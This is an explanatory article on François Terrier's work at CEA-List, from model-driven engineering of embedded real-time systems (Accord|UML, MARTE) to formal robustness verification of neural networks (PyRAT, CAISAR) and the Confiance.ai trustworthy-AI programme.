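# François Terrier on engineering trustworthy and certifiable AI in France

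## Who is François Terrier, and what did Terrier work on before trustworthy AI?

François Terrier is a research director at the CEA, France's atomic and alternative energies commission. In recent years Terrier has worked on trustworthy AI, meaning AI whose developers can give users and authorities evidence that it works safely and as intended. Before that, Terrier worked on software engineering for cars, aircraft and power plants. Companies in those industries have to show why a system is safe before they put it into service, and Terrier argues that they must do the same for AI.

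After a PhD in artificial intelligence, Terrier spent ten years working on expert systems, programs that reason from rules supplied by human specialists. In 1994 Terrier moved to system and software engineering, and later headed the CEA department for that field. According to the biographical note in Terrier's *No Trust without regulation!* (2023), Terrier took on the job of building the CEA's trustworthy AI programme in 2019 and became director of programmes at CEA-List, the CEA's institute for digital systems, in 2022. A 2025 speaker biography, SIDO Lyon's *François Terrier*, dates the AI job to 2020, though it describes a wider programme that also included embedded and frugal AI.

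As of 2025, Terrier was still director of programmes and also the CEA's Senior Fellow for AI. CNRS's *National research programme Artificial intelligence (PEPR IA)* lists Terrier as one of the programme's three directors, for the CEA. CEA-List's own AI programme now has a different head, Cédric Gouy-Pailler, whom the CEA introduced in that role in August in *Les grands modèles de langage sont-ils (aussi) des hackeurs ?* (2026).

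CEA-List has about 1,000 employees and an annual operating budget of more than €137 million, according to its *2025 Scientific Report* (2026). It works on systems engineering, AI, computing, instrumentation and cybersecurity. More than 80% of its funding comes from outside and it has some 200 partner companies, so it has a strong reason to produce methods that industrial engineers will adopt.

### From requirement to certificate

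A critical system is one whose failure can kill, injure or cause serious damage, such as a flight control system or a railway signal. A car's cruise control is a modest example, but it shows how engineers build such software.

The engineers start from a requirement that the regulator take over promptly when the driver switches it on. Testers can't measure "promptly", so the engineers write a specification, a precise statement of what the system must do and under what conditions. It might require all processing triggered by the start command to end within 100 milliseconds. Designers then split the system into parts, such as one that reads the speed, one that computes a correction and one that commands the motor, and give each a share of the 100 milliseconds. Programmers write the code. Throughout, the team records which requirement each part is meant to satisfy. This record provides traceability,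 the ability to link each element of the finished system to the requirement that justifies it. Terrier stresses that in a conventional program, an engineer can justify any value by the initial requirement that produced it.

Verification and validation come next. Verification checks that the system meets its specification, and validation checks that the specification meets the real need. For example, a regulator can pass verification by taking over in 80 milliseconds as specified, but fail validation because the specification left out steep hills.

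Most verification is testing, which checks only a sample of cases, so a program that runs a thousand times without a fault may still fail on the next run. Formal methods are mathematical techniques that prove a property for all cases covered by a model. If the model of a regulator leaves out broken sensors, the proof doesn't establish how the regulator behaves when a sensor breaks. For a long time, many computer scientists thought formal methods were hopeless for real programs. Terrier recalls a 1979 article in which Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis concluded that "program verification is bound to fail". Certification processes in aeronautics, railways and nuclear power now recommend these methods.

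Certification is a recognised body's formal finding that the system meets the rules for its field of use. The body relies on evidence the developers have built up, which consists of the specification, trace records, test results and proofs. More testing at the end cannot make up for failing to write down a requirement precisely at the start.

### Accord|UML: building software from models

Errors can enter this process when one person turns a text into a design, and again when another turns the design into code. Model-driven engineering is meant to prevent such errors by developing software from precise models that tools can analyse and turn into code. The models are usually drawn in the Unified Modeling Language (UML), a family of diagrams for describing software.

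CEA-List's version of the idea, Accord|UML, goes back at least to 1998, when Terrier presented the approach at a UML conference with two colleagues, A. Lanusse and Sébastien Gérard. *Model Driven Engineering for Embedded Real-Time Systems* (Tanguy, Gérard and colleagues, 2006), which lists Terrier among its four authors, describes a method and tools that a CEA-List team had been developing for several years, covering everything from requirement analysis to an executable prototype. Terrier regularly co-authored papers on this work and directed the CEA's research in the area, but it is not clear from the joint papers which ideas were Terrier's.

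The method is for embedded real-time systems. "Embedded" means built into a larger device, and "real-time" means that a correct answer that comes too late counts as a fault. Terrier and Gérard (2006), in *MDE Benefits for Distributed, Real Time and Embedded Systems*, give the fullest account of why such systems are hard to program. Performance requirements are tight, so programmers tend to mix the code that handles timing with the code that performs the system's function, and nobody can change one without understanding the other. The same specification may also have to run on very different hardware and operating systems.

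Their remedy is to use two kinds of abstraction. Vertical abstraction produces models at different levels of detail as development proceeds. The most abstract model shows the regulator as a closed box that takes commands and controls speed. A more detailed one shows it as a set of objects, and the most detailed shows it as a set of tasks on a particular operating system. Horizontal abstraction produces models of different aspects of the system at the same level of detail. A timing analyst needs a model of tasks and deadlines, an architect needs one of functions, and a tester needs one of scenarios. Tools should derive one specialised model from another so that engineers don't have to redraw it by hand.

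The work goes through four phases:

- In preliminary analysis, engineers rewrite the specification in unambiguous form. They turn requirements into use cases and break these down into sequence diagrams, which show the messages that pass between the system, still a closed box, and its surroundings.
- Detailed analysis opens the box. Interaction diagrams and state diagrams now describe the parts and their behaviour.
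- For validation and testing, engineers transform the detailed model into one that they can check. Slides from the same year, Terrier (2006), in *Component models for embedded systems*, show a tool that explores the model's behaviour by symbolic execution (it runs the model on symbols that stand for whole ranges of values), generates test sequences and loads them back into the diagrams.
- For prototyping, a generator applies standard design patterns to the detailed model and produces a program of several parallel tasks, which runs on CEA-List's own Accord platform.

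### The speed regulator

Terrier and Gérard use the car's speed regulator as their example. One object manages the regulation and holds the target speed, a second returns the current speed on request, and a third accepts commands to change the motor's torque.

Accord|UML treats such parts as real-time objects. Standard UML already has an "active object", which can process messages on its own, but it specifies little else about how that object behaves. A real-time object controls its own state and parallel activity. It works like a server. A message triggers a task, and the deadline or period attached to the message applies to the task.

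While the regulator is on, a cycle repeats at 100 Hz, that is, every 10 milliseconds. If the car's speed is above 30, the manager runs the regulation routine, and at 30 or below it switches the regulation off. The routine reads the current speed, computes a correction and sends it to the motor. In the slides the formula for the correction is

change in torque = k × arctan(target speed − current speed)

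where k is a constant. The arctangent grows almost in proportion to small errors and then flattens out. An error of 1 gives a correction of about 0.79k and an error of 10 gives 1.47k, while no error, however large, gives more than about 1.57k. The motor therefore never receives a wild command.

That formula doesn't include timing. An engineer declares the 100 Hz as an annotation on the state diagram, and the tools must achieve it on a given platform. The slides also show the style Terrier wanted to replace, a single diagram that mixes a timer, the on-off logic and the arithmetic.

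A second annotation sets an end-to-end deadline for starting regulation. Every activity in the system that the start message triggers must end within 100 milliseconds of the message's arrival. This deadline is separate from the 10-millisecond regulation cycle, so a regulator could keep to its cycle and still miss the deadline by taking 130 milliseconds to start.

### Why an executable model must be deterministic and complete

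Engineers want to run a model before the product is finished, either in an interpreter or by generating code from it. Terrier and Gérard set two conditions for this. The model must be deterministic, so that it always behaves the same way from the same initial situation. Otherwise, a simulation shows only one of several possible behaviours, and the final code may have another. The model must also be complete, with all the data a tool needs to analyse the behaviour and generate something that runs. Otherwise, the tool has to rely on assumptions or a programmer has to add the missing data by hand, which brings back the hand-over that the method was meant to remove.

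UML on its own meets neither condition. It offers a framework for describing actions but no standard notation for writing an algorithm. CEA-List met the completeness condition by adding an action language with equivalent text and diagram forms, and by using the markup language MathML for the mathematics.

In UML, an object's state machine takes one message from its queue and finishes processing it before taking the next. The standard does not specify which message comes next, which can make the object's behavior nondeterministic. In Accord|UML, every message has a timing constraint, and the object takes the message with the earliest deadline.

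Suppose the motor controller is busy until the 2-millisecond mark, when two messages are waiting. Message A arrived at 0 milliseconds, needs 9 milliseconds of processing and is due at 100. Message B arrived at 1 millisecond, needs 3 milliseconds and is due at 11.

- In order of arrival, A runs from 2 to 11 and B from 11 to 14. B is 3 milliseconds late.
- With the earliest deadline first, B runs from 2 to 5 and A from 5 to 14. Both are on time.

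UML allows both orders. A team could simulate the model with a tool that uses the second order, find no fault, and then generate code with a tool that uses the first. Once the profile sets the rule, the diagram has the same meaning in both tools.

The rule determines the order of two messages with different deadlines (two with the same deadline need a further rule), but it does not guarantee that every message is on time. If the controller had been idle at 0 milliseconds, it would have started on A at once and finished at 9, and B would have run from 9 to 12, finishing a millisecond late. No queueing rule helps in that case, because B had not yet arrived when the controller chose A. Engineers use schedulability analysis to determine whether a set of tasks can always meet its deadlines.

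Terrier and Gérard mostly offer their own experience as evidence that the method works. They conclude that model-driven techniques "more than cover" the needs of embedded development, but they give no figures for development time or errors avoided. The slides include one measurement, from related CEA-List work on OSEK, an operating system standard for small automotive computers. A single component took 2.71 kilobytes of permanent memory, and the generated layer that connected it to the platform took 23.8 kilobytes, nearly nine times as much. Terrier called this a small footprint, but on a tightly constrained chip the connecting layer would still account for most of the memory used, at least with only one component.

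Terrier and Gérard acknowledge that engineers who move from code to models still need traceability, configuration management and version management. They write that model-driven engineering will succeed in industry only if every tool that claims to support it has solutions for these. This is a large reservation, because certification depends heavily on traceability. The slides show the tool chain keeping a trace as it generates the skeleton of the detailed model, which covers one step of the process.

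### MARTE: from a laboratory's method to a standard

A profile is a standard way to extend UML to a particular domain. Accord|UML was one laboratory's profile, and a company that adopted it depended on CEA-List's tools. The Object Management Group (OMG), the industry body that maintains UML, already had a profile for timing and performance, but it was based on the older UML 1. Gérard and Selic report in *The UML* that users had found it not expressive enough. It also gave too little support for designing hardware and software together. The OMG called for a successor, and in June 2007 it accepted MARTE (Modeling and Analysis of Real-Time and Embedded systems).

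Terrier co-wrote the most detailed explanation of the profile, a chapter by Gérard, Espinoza and colleagues (2010) in *Modeling Languages for Real-Time and Embedded Systems*. Four of its parts matter most here.

MARTE has three ways to represent time. Chronometric time measures durations, such as the regulator's 10 milliseconds. Logical time records only the order of events, such as the speed reading coming before the motor command. Synchronous time also lets two events happen at the same instant.

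It describes the platform (processors, memory, buses and operating system) as a set of resources, each providing services with finite capacity.

The engineer keeps one model of the application and one of the platform, and a third model allocates elements of the first to elements of the second. This mapping can include figures such as a worst-case execution time. If the regulation routine runs every 10 milliseconds and needs at most 2 milliseconds on one processor, it uses up to 20% of that processor. On a cheaper chip where it needs up to 6 milliseconds, it uses up to 60%, and the engineer can work this out before buying the chip.

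Schedulability analysis uses those figures. MARTE relies on existing analysis tools and adds no new analysis technique. The engineer annotates the UML model, a converter translates it into the tool's input format, and a second converter can put the results back into the original diagrams.

Accord|UML influenced the MARTE standard, whose "real-time unit" was partly inspired by the Accord real-time object, as Gérard and colleagues acknowledge. Their example is again a cruise control, in which a cruise controller and an obstacle detector run in parallel and share a speedometer. The designer marks the speedometer as "guarded" so that only one of them can use it at a time.

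It is clearer who led the work on MARTE than on Accord|UML. A consortium of 20 organisations wrote the proposal, including Thales, Lockheed Martin, IBM, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, the French computer science institute Inria and CEA-List. Gérard was the most prominent CEA-List researcher in the consortium and the public lead of the CEA-List team, in which Terrier contributed to parts of the standard. OMG's *MARTE References* names Gérard as coordinator of the site and lists 13 papers, mostly from 2007. Gérard co-wrote six of them and Terrier co-wrote one, on modelling the software platform. Terrier also co-wrote a 2006 workshop paper on schedulability analysis.

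Papyrus is an open-source editor in which engineers can draw such models. It runs on Eclipse, a platform for programming tools, and supports standard UML and profiles such as MARTE, so a user can mark an object as a real-time unit and pass the model to a code generator or an analysis tool. Gérard again led the development at CEA-List. In 2006 the Accord modules still ran inside a commercial IBM product. According to Terrier's biographical note, Terrier "led actions" as head of department to build open tool chains that run from requirements to the integration of equipment, though the note does not mention Papyrus by name.

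Industry's use of this work is harder to judge. CEA-List developed Accord|UML in regular contact with the carmaker PSA, Thales, the electricity company EDF and the aerospace group EADS, but research collaboration doesn't show that they used it in products. Gérard and colleagues wrote in 2010 that industry had already applied MARTE "extensively in practice", citing a list of projects on the OMG's MARTE website. However, they had designed the language, and a list of projects is better evidence of interest than of shipped systems. MARTE's uptake by other standards is better documented. The specification of AADL, an architecture language from the engineering society SAE, has an annex on expressing AADL models in MARTE.

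MARTE's designers, Gérard and Selic, also conceded that the language is "incomplete" by itself, since it prescribes no method, and they expected each domain to develop its own guidance. A firm that adopted MARTE had to decide which of its many concepts to use and in what order, which is extra work for a team already under a certification deadline.

Ansgar Radermacher, a co-author of the 2006 Accord|UML work, shared a best-paper award in August 2025 for a study of how language models can answer questions about large automotive software models. CEA-List is also helping to represent the CEA in the Eclipse open-source alliance. These are signs that the laboratory is still active, but they don't show how many engineers use MARTE or Papyrus on critical systems today.

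## Why is machine learning hard to certify, and what methods does Terrier propose?

In a conventional program, engineers can justify each value by a requirement, as with the speed regulator's 100-millisecond deadline. A neural network is a formula with thousands or even billions of numbers, called weights. Engineers generally can't justify individual weights by a requirement, because a training algorithm sets them, adjusting them step by step until the formula gives mostly right answers on a set of examples.

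In the 2023 paper, Terrier illustrates this point with hyper-parameters, which are settings such as the number of layers in the network. Developers choose these settings themselves, but mostly by trying several values and keeping whichever scores best. Terrier blames both the lack of usable traces and the loose definition of the task. "Detect pedestrians" is no more precise than "take over promptly", and developers usually collect labelled photographs instead of writing a precise version.

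Expert systems, Terrier's first field, have a milder form of the problem. Each rule is readable, but developers don't derive the rules by refining an overall requirement, so nobody can say exactly what the whole set is supposed to achieve.

### Two viewpoints on trust

The European Commission's criteria for trustworthy AI include fairness, explainability, robustness and accuracy. Terrier says these criteria are not yet well defined and sometimes conflict, and he sorts them by who needs them. Users decide whether a system is acceptable, and they care about explanations, fairness and effects on society. Engineers have to qualify the system for its field of use, so they need evidence on safety, reliability, cybersecurity and traceability. The two groups also want different kinds of explanation, since users want to know the reason for a decision, while engineers want to understand the system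 well enough to predict what it will decide next.

Terrier considers both viewpoints necessary but prioritizes the engineers' view for critical systems. Most of the paper's methods serve that view, and a proof of robustness gives a user no information about fairness.

### Risk analysis and the operational design domain

Qualification starts with the risks, and CEA researchers have been building a model of those specific to AI, which analysts can add to an ordinary safety analysis. The results help to define the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the system is designed to work properly. For a camera that detects pedestrians, the ODD might be daylight, dry roads and speeds up to 50 km/h. Fog is then outside the ODD, and the designers need some way to detect it and hand over control. Engineers can specify these conditions even if they can't define a pedestrian, and Terrier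 calls the ODD a key to formalising the specification of an AI system.

They still have to check that it does. Terrier considers testing fundamental but unsatisfactory, because there are too many possible inputs and no good measure of how many the tests have covered. Even a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 separate values. Formal methods could fill part of the gap, and Terrier distinguishes three situations in which engineers might use them.

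### What formal methods can prove

Symbolic AI consists of rules and constraints with an exact mathematical meaning, so tools can reason about them directly. It is still hard to certify because there are so many rules, often without any hierarchy, and no specification of the whole. Terrier proposes that AI developers and validation teams work together from the start. They may use a formal design language that guarantees properties such as consistency by construction, an approach the CEA has developed with a tool called Colibri.

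Some learned systems have a formal specification. Terrier's example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Each of its 45 small neural networks takes five inputs, including the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both, and scores five possible advisories. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall, 2024) quotes one of the ten properties that researchers check on these networks: if the other aircraft is at least 55,947.691 feet away and much slower than the system's own aircraft, the score for "clear of conflict" must be at most 1,500. This limits one score but doesn't force the network to choose that advisory. ACAS Xu also has a complete look-up table of correct decisions, so engineers can set the much stronger requirement that the network always make a decision the table allows.

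A simulator can also serve as the specification. It turns a description of a scene, such as a pedestrian ten metres ahead, into an image. The engineer then tries to prove that the network finds the pedestrian in every image the simulator can produce, though the proof's value for real scenes depends on how accurately the simulator represents them.

Most image and sound recognition has no formal specification. Lemesle and colleagues explain that engineers cannot define the correct answer for every input, because that is the very problem they are using a network to solve. They can still prove robustness, the stability of the output when the input changes slightly. For a classifier N, an input x₀ and a maximum change ε, local robustness means that

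for every x′ with ‖x₀ − x′‖ ≤ ε, N gives x′ the same class as x₀.

Distance here is the largest change to any single value, so for an image the statement covers every picture whose pixel values each differ from the original by at most ε.

### How a robustness proof works

Suppose a neuron computes y = 2a − b + 1 from two readings, a = 1 and b = 0.5, and each may be wrong by up to 0.1. Then a lies in [0.9, 1.1] and b in [0.4, 0.6]. Doubling a gives [1.8, 2.2], and −b lies in [−0.6, −0.4]. Adding the two lower ends and 1 gives 2.2, and adding the two upper ends and 1 gives 2.8, so y lies in [2.2, 2.8].

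Many networks then apply a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves this interval unchanged. A tool repeats the calculation for every neuron, layer by layer, until it has an interval for each output. If the specification requires y to stay above 2, the proof is complete and covers infinitely many combinations of a and b, more than anyone could test.

But intervals can be too loose. For x in [0.9, 1.1], the expression x − x is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives [−0.2, 0.2] because it treats the two occurrences of x as unrelated. This happens constantly in a network, where many neurons share inputs. For example, a second neuron, z = 2a + b, also lies in [2.2, 2.8], so interval arithmetic gives [−0.6, 0.6] for the difference y − z. But 2a cancels out, leaving 1 − 2b, which lies in [−0.2, 0.2]. If the specification requires a difference below 0.5, the network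 is safe, but interval arithmetic can't prove it.

Zonotopes correct this by keeping track of where each uncertainty came from. Write a = 1 + 0.1e₁ and b = 0.5 + 0.1e₂, where e₁ and e₂ can each take any value from −1 to 1. Then

y = 2.5 + 0.2e₁ − 0.1e₂
z = 2.5 + 0.2e₁ + 0.1e₂
y − z = −0.2e₂

which gives [−0.2, 0.2] exactly. Zonotopes lose precision too when a neuron's range includes both negative and positive values, because ReLU bends at zero and the tool has to enclose the bend in a larger shape. The tool can then split the problem, for example into low and high values of a, and try to prove each half. Every split adds work. Computing the exact set of outputs of a ReLU network is NP-complete, which means that no known method avoids an explosion of work in the worst case.

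### PyRAT, CAISAR and the mooring lines

CEA-List has been developing PyRAT, a tool that automates such proofs, since 2019. It reports a property as proved or false only when the result is mathematically certain, and otherwise returns "unknown". It can also account for rounding errors in computer arithmetic, but only on ordinary processors, and users can switch this off for speed. A certification body would want to know whether a proof accounted for these errors. Terrier co-wrote the 2022 paper on ReCIPH, a rule PyRAT can use to decide which input to split, but he is not an author of the PyRAT paper.

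The CAISAR platform connects PyRAT and rival tools. Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025), in *The CAISAR Platform*, complain that the field has concentrated on local robustness and that the property a tool proves often differs from the one the engineer has in mind. For instance, software usually rescales sensor data before the network receives it. If the specification leaves out this step, the proof may cover different inputs from those in the real system. In CAISAR, the engineer writes the whole property, including the rescaling, in one language, and the platform translates it for nine verification tools. CAISAR can also express properties of several networks at once.

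In Terrier's industrial example, the CEA worked for the engineering company Technip Energies to verify an AI system that monitors offshore platforms for broken mooring lines. According to Terrier, the CEA formally established the domain in which the system meets its specification and proved that it is robust to realistic disturbances of the input data. The proofs do not cover conditions outside that domain or show that the specification describes the sea correctly. Terrier doesn't give the size of the network or of the disturbances, so it is hard to judge how demanding the proof was.

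### How large a network can tools verify?

The annual VNN-COMP competition gives better evidence. The organisers run all tools on hardware of equal cost, award 10 points for a correct answer and deduct 150 for a wrong one. PyRAT came third in 2023 and second in 2024. It came third of seven in 2025, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

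In July 2026 it was third of 13, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. One of the nine authors works at CEA-List. PyRAT settled 2,679 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 79%, without a wrong answer. The winner, α,β-CROWN from a team led by the University of Illinois, settled 94%. Some of the results show how much depends on the type of network:

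| Networks | Weights per network | Problems | PyRAT: proved / refuted | α,β-CROWN: proved / refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 / 47 | 139 / 47 |
| Small sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 387 / 660 | 418 / 662 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 200 | 75 / 35 | 139 / 38 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 15 / 0 | 18 / 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 70 / 0 | 123 / 0 |
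| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 36 |

"Refuted" means the tool found an input that breaks the property. The ACAS Xu row shows the clearest progress since Terrier's paper, which described such proofs as achievable in theory but held back by the number of combinations. Early tools took from seconds to days on each problem and never finished some. PyRAT now settles every problem within a 116-second limit.

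VGG16 has 138 million weights, but its size overstates the difficulty of those problems, because some change only a single pixel. Architecture can matter more than size. PyRAT failed on 130 of 200 cases involving transformers, the design behind language models, even though the networks had fewer than 80,000 weights and the allowed change was only 1/255 of the brightness range. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but this benchmark is poor at exposing false proofs, and ACT gave ten faulty answers on other benchmarks.

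Neither tool proved the required property in any of the 45 traffic-sign cases, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 36 of them. These results are discouraging for anyone who wants to use such networks in a car.

### Robust does not mean correct

A robustness proof shows that a network's output stays the same for every input within a distance ε of a chosen input. A person still has to establish that the output is correct. For example, a network that labels every image "pedestrian" is perfectly robust, because no change to the input alters its output, but it is useless. The proof also doesn't cover a new camera image unless that image lies within ε of one already checked.

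Engineers can combine the two questions by counting the test images that a network classifies correctly and for which a tool can also prove robustness. Ladner and colleagues include figures for networks trained to make such proofs easier. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, one network classified 83.5% of images correctly, and the proofs covered 66.0% for changes of up to 2/255. For changes of up to 8/255, the figures for a network of the same design were 57.2% and 35.5%. These are still percentages of a test set, so they are the kind of statistical evidence that formal methods were supposed to go beyond.

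Terrier also points to evidence from tools that identify which features of an input a network uses. PARTICUL, from CEA researchers and others, searches images for recurring parts of objects. An engineer has some reason to believe that a bird classifier learned what its designers intended if it relies on beaks, and a reason to reject it if it relies on the background. But PARTICUL learns these parts from data, so its output is a clue for a human reviewer and proves nothing about the network's behaviour.

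Even a correct network can be part of an unsafe system. In a 2026 report on a related competition, Sasaki and colleagues distinguish properties of a network alone from the behaviour of the machine it controls. An ACAS Xu network may always give the advisory its table requires, but a proof that two aircraft stay apart must also account for how they move and how quickly the pilots respond.

### The objection of 1979

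De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued that mathematicians trust a theorem because colleagues read its proof, discuss it and use it in their own work. They thought proofs about programs were too long and dull for anyone to do this, so they could not see how verification would "affect anyone's confidence about programs". Terrier replies that certification processes nevertheless came to recommend formal methods, and expects engineers to adapt that experience to AI fairly quickly.

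That reply shows that one confident prediction failed, but networks differ from programs. Programmers can divide a program into parts and specify and prove each one separately, but a trained network rarely has such parts. The results since 2023 support Terrier on speed and scale for small networks, but faster tools don't supply a missing specification.

The point about confidence also still partly holds. When a verifier finds a counterexample, anyone can check it by running the network on it. When a verifier reports a proof, users mostly have to trust the software. NeuralSAT, which came second in 2025, gave 94 answers in 2026 that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The 2026 runner-up, Vibecheck, had no such errors, but its developers created it in two months with the coding agent Claude Code. Ladner and colleagues want tools to eventually output proofs that can be checked separately.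 This would be a good answer to the 1979 objection, because a second, simpler program could check the proofs that people won't read.

The analogy is much weaker for language models. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) considers a verifier that can only query a model and observe its answers. In the worst case, it must try every possible input. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments, there are about 10⁴⁷ texts of just ten fragments. PyRAT and similar tools avoid trying every input because they use the model's weights, but they need a well-defined set of inputs. Such a set is harder to define for text than for images, because adding "not" to a sentence can reverse its meaning, while a pedestrian in an image is still a pedestrian after a small change in brightness.

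The sentence classifiers in the table show how researchers work around this. A language model converts each sentence into a list of numbers, and a network with 4,000 weights sorts these lists, for example to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot. The proof covers only the small network, and even there α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 662 of the 1,080 properties. Some researchers are now applying zonotopes to language models themselves. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) does this, and notes that verifiers usually give up completeness to handle large networks. They may then return "unknown" for a property that is true. Even a proof of stability would not establish that a chatbot's medical advice is sound.

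### Embedded AI: proving the network that actually runs

Critical systems are often embedded, and Terrier warns that this adds a stage at which earlier proofs can lose their validity.

One cause is compression, such as rounding a network's weights to save memory. Suppose a neuron computes y = 2.04a − 0.97b + 1 and its compressed version computes y = 2a − b + 1. With the same ranges for a and b as before, the original never falls below 2.254, but the compressed version can fall to 2.2. If the specification requires at least 2.25, the proof is valid for the original, but the compressed product violates the requirement. CAISAR partly addresses this by letting an engineer state that two networks' outputs never differ by more than a set amount. Here they differ by at most 0.062, so the compressed version would still meet a minimum of 2.19.

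Deployment can also change results. Different calculation libraries, or processors working in parallel, may add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently. VNN-COMP's organisers met this problem even on ordinary computers, and had to specify the exact version of the software that runs the networks because a counterexample close to the limit could otherwise be valid on one system and invalid on another. On an embedded chip, the network may also share the processor with other functions, some more critical than others, which brings back the timing problems that Accord|UML was meant to manage.

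Hardware faults are the hardest to fit into a proof, because the proof assumes that the weights in memory are correct. In the usual 32-bit format, flipping one bit can turn the weight 2 into 0. The neuron then computes y = −b + 1, and its output falls from [2.2, 2.8] to [0.4, 0.6]. Large networks use a lot of memory, so there are more places where such a fault can occur. Terrier asks how engineers should detect and correct these errors but does not propose a strategy. Verification researchers have begun to address this problem. The latest version of NNV, a tool from Vanderbilt University, can analyse a network whose weights vary within set limits.

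## What did Confiance.ai test, and what did it leave behind?

French companies and laboratories tested methods of this kind on industrial cases in the research programme Confiance.ai ("confiance" is French for "trust"). The programme began in January 2021 as the technology pillar of a *Grand Défi*, a state-funded "grand challenge" to make AI systems secure, reliable and certifiable. The other two pillars dealt with standards and evaluating applications. IRT SystemX, a technological research institute, led the programme until it ended in 2024.

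Nine of the 13 founding members were companies: Air Liquide, Airbus, Atos, Naval Group, Renault, Safran, Sopra Steria, Thales and Valeo. The other four were the CEA, Inria, SystemX and its sister institute IRT Saint Exupéry. About 50 organisations eventually took part. In a press release, *"Confiance.ai" programme* (2021), the partners announced a budget of €45 million over four years. The state's investment programme paid €30 million, according to the news site ActuIA.

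Terrier's clearest contribution is a paper that sets out the programme's reasoning, *The wall of safety for AI* (Braunschweig, Gelin and Terrier, 2022). Bertrand Braunschweig worked at SystemX and Rodolphe Gelin at Renault, which supplied one of the test cases. Terrier was by then in charge of the CEA's AI work, but his SIDO Lyon biography lists no official role in Confiance.ai. In 2024 Juliette Mattioli of Thales chaired the steering committee and Fabien Mangeant of Air Liquide chaired the executive committee, according to IRT SystemX's *Confiance.ai reveals its tool-based methods* (2024).

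### Five walls

Braunschweig and colleagues warn that AI is heading fast towards five "walls", any one of which could halt its progress. They say this could bring a third "AI winter", a loss of funding and interest like those of the 1970s and 1990s, though none has followed.

The wall of trust is that people reject systems they don't trust. The discussion of "safety" is mostly about cybersecurity, such as stickers that prevent a car's camera from recognising a stop sign, or false examples that an attacker slips into the training data. The interaction wall is misunderstanding between people and machines in critical situations. The energy wall is the electricity needed to train large networks. "Inhumanity" is the lack of abilities that come naturally to humans, such as common sense and causal reasoning.

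The programme took on only part of this. It left inhumanity to long-term research, treated energy mainly as a constraint on embedded systems, and put off dedicated work on security. The authors chose the broad word "trust" to allow for every factor that makes AI beneficial, but write that, at least in the first phases, "trustworthy" could be understood as "safe". This fits Terrier's preference for the engineers' view of trust. The first test cases involved things like welds and aircraft, so fairness hardly came up.

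### From data to deployment

The programme followed the four main stages of developing a machine-learning component, and a further project covered engineering and certification methods for the whole system.

The CEA supplied Pixano and SystemX supplied DebiAI, two data management tools that help engineers check the quality and completeness of training data.

In the design stage, developers try to make the network robust. One way is to build a 1-Lipschitz network, whose score can never change by more than its input does. Suppose such a network accepts a weld when the score is above zero, and gives one photograph a score of 0.3. No change to the photograph smaller than 0.3 can then reverse the decision, so engineers get a guarantee without a separate proof tool. Two other methods are randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer, and adversarial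 training, which also trains the network on images altered to fool it.

Engineers verify the finished network with tests and proofs, but after deployment the system also has to detect when conditions have changed. Braunschweig and colleagues wanted components that monitor whether they are still inside the ODD (the conditions the system was designed for), raise an alert near its boundary and stop once they are outside it. This requires defining the ODD as formally as possible.

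The partners tested tools for all four stages on real products. A company that offered a case had to share its data and explain how it had developed the feature, and the product's owner had to take part in the evaluation. Some firms had trade secrets to protect and could only supply public data or well-known networks as stand-ins, which made it harder to judge whether a method would work for a whole system. The first six cases were road scenes, aerial photographs, welds, visual inspection of parts, demand forecasts for liquid air, and the collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu.

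### The welds that Renault's managers did not trust

Renault had trained a neural network to judge welds from photographs and help a human inspector find faults. The welds are on the chassis, so a bad one can endanger the people in the car. Renault chose a neural network partly because factory staff without software training could train it on new examples. It classified welds very well, but the factory's quality managers still did not trust it. Confiance.ai's task was to build arguments that might persuade them.

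Engineers first tested robustness by adding faults to the photographs, including blur, changes in lighting and dead pixels, and measuring how the error grew as each fault got worse. Braunschweig and colleagues call this a very simple example. They point out that only the factory can determine which faults occur, how strong they get and how the error curve relates to the quality requirement.

The engineers then tried to find out which parts of the image affected the network's output. The occlusion method covers one patch of the image at a time and records how much the score changes. RISE does something similar with random masks, while LIME and KernelSHAP fit a simple model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the image. The maps showed that one part of the weld had a particularly strong effect. This could help convince a manager that the network had learned to use the right part of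 the image, but a network can do that and still give the wrong result. The programme tested about a dozen explanation methods, and Braunschweig and colleagues concluded that none was a full solution.

### AIMOS: testing without knowing the right answer

CEA-List also used the weld photographs to try out AIMOS (AI Metamorphism Observing Software), a testing tool that it developed within Confiance.ai. Ordinary tests compare a network's answer with the correct one, so somebody has to label every image. Metamorphic testing needs only a rule for how the answer should change when the input changes. If t is a change to the input and s is the matching change to the answer, the network N should satisfy

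N(t(x)) = s(N(x)).

For a weld, t might blur the photograph slightly, and s leaves the answer unchanged, because the blur doesn't affect whether the weld is good. For ACAS Xu, t mirrors the angle at which the other aircraft approaches, and s swaps left and right. If the network's output is a left turn in the original situation, it should be a right turn in the mirrored one.

AIMOS generates the altered inputs and counts how often the rule holds. In the Renault case, engineers used the counts to rank several models by how stable they were on poor images. On ACAS Xu, CEA-List's *Can artificial intelligence models be trusted?* reports that 42 of the 45 networks were more than 95% stable, but the other three reached only 60% to 70%. In *CAISAR*, Girard-Satabin, Alberti and colleagues (2022) report that the networks behaved as expected in 99.8% of cases where the previous answer was "right", but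 in only 89.7% where it was "clear of conflict". Since the aircraft's situation is symmetrical, these failures are a sign that the networks learned something their designers did not intend.

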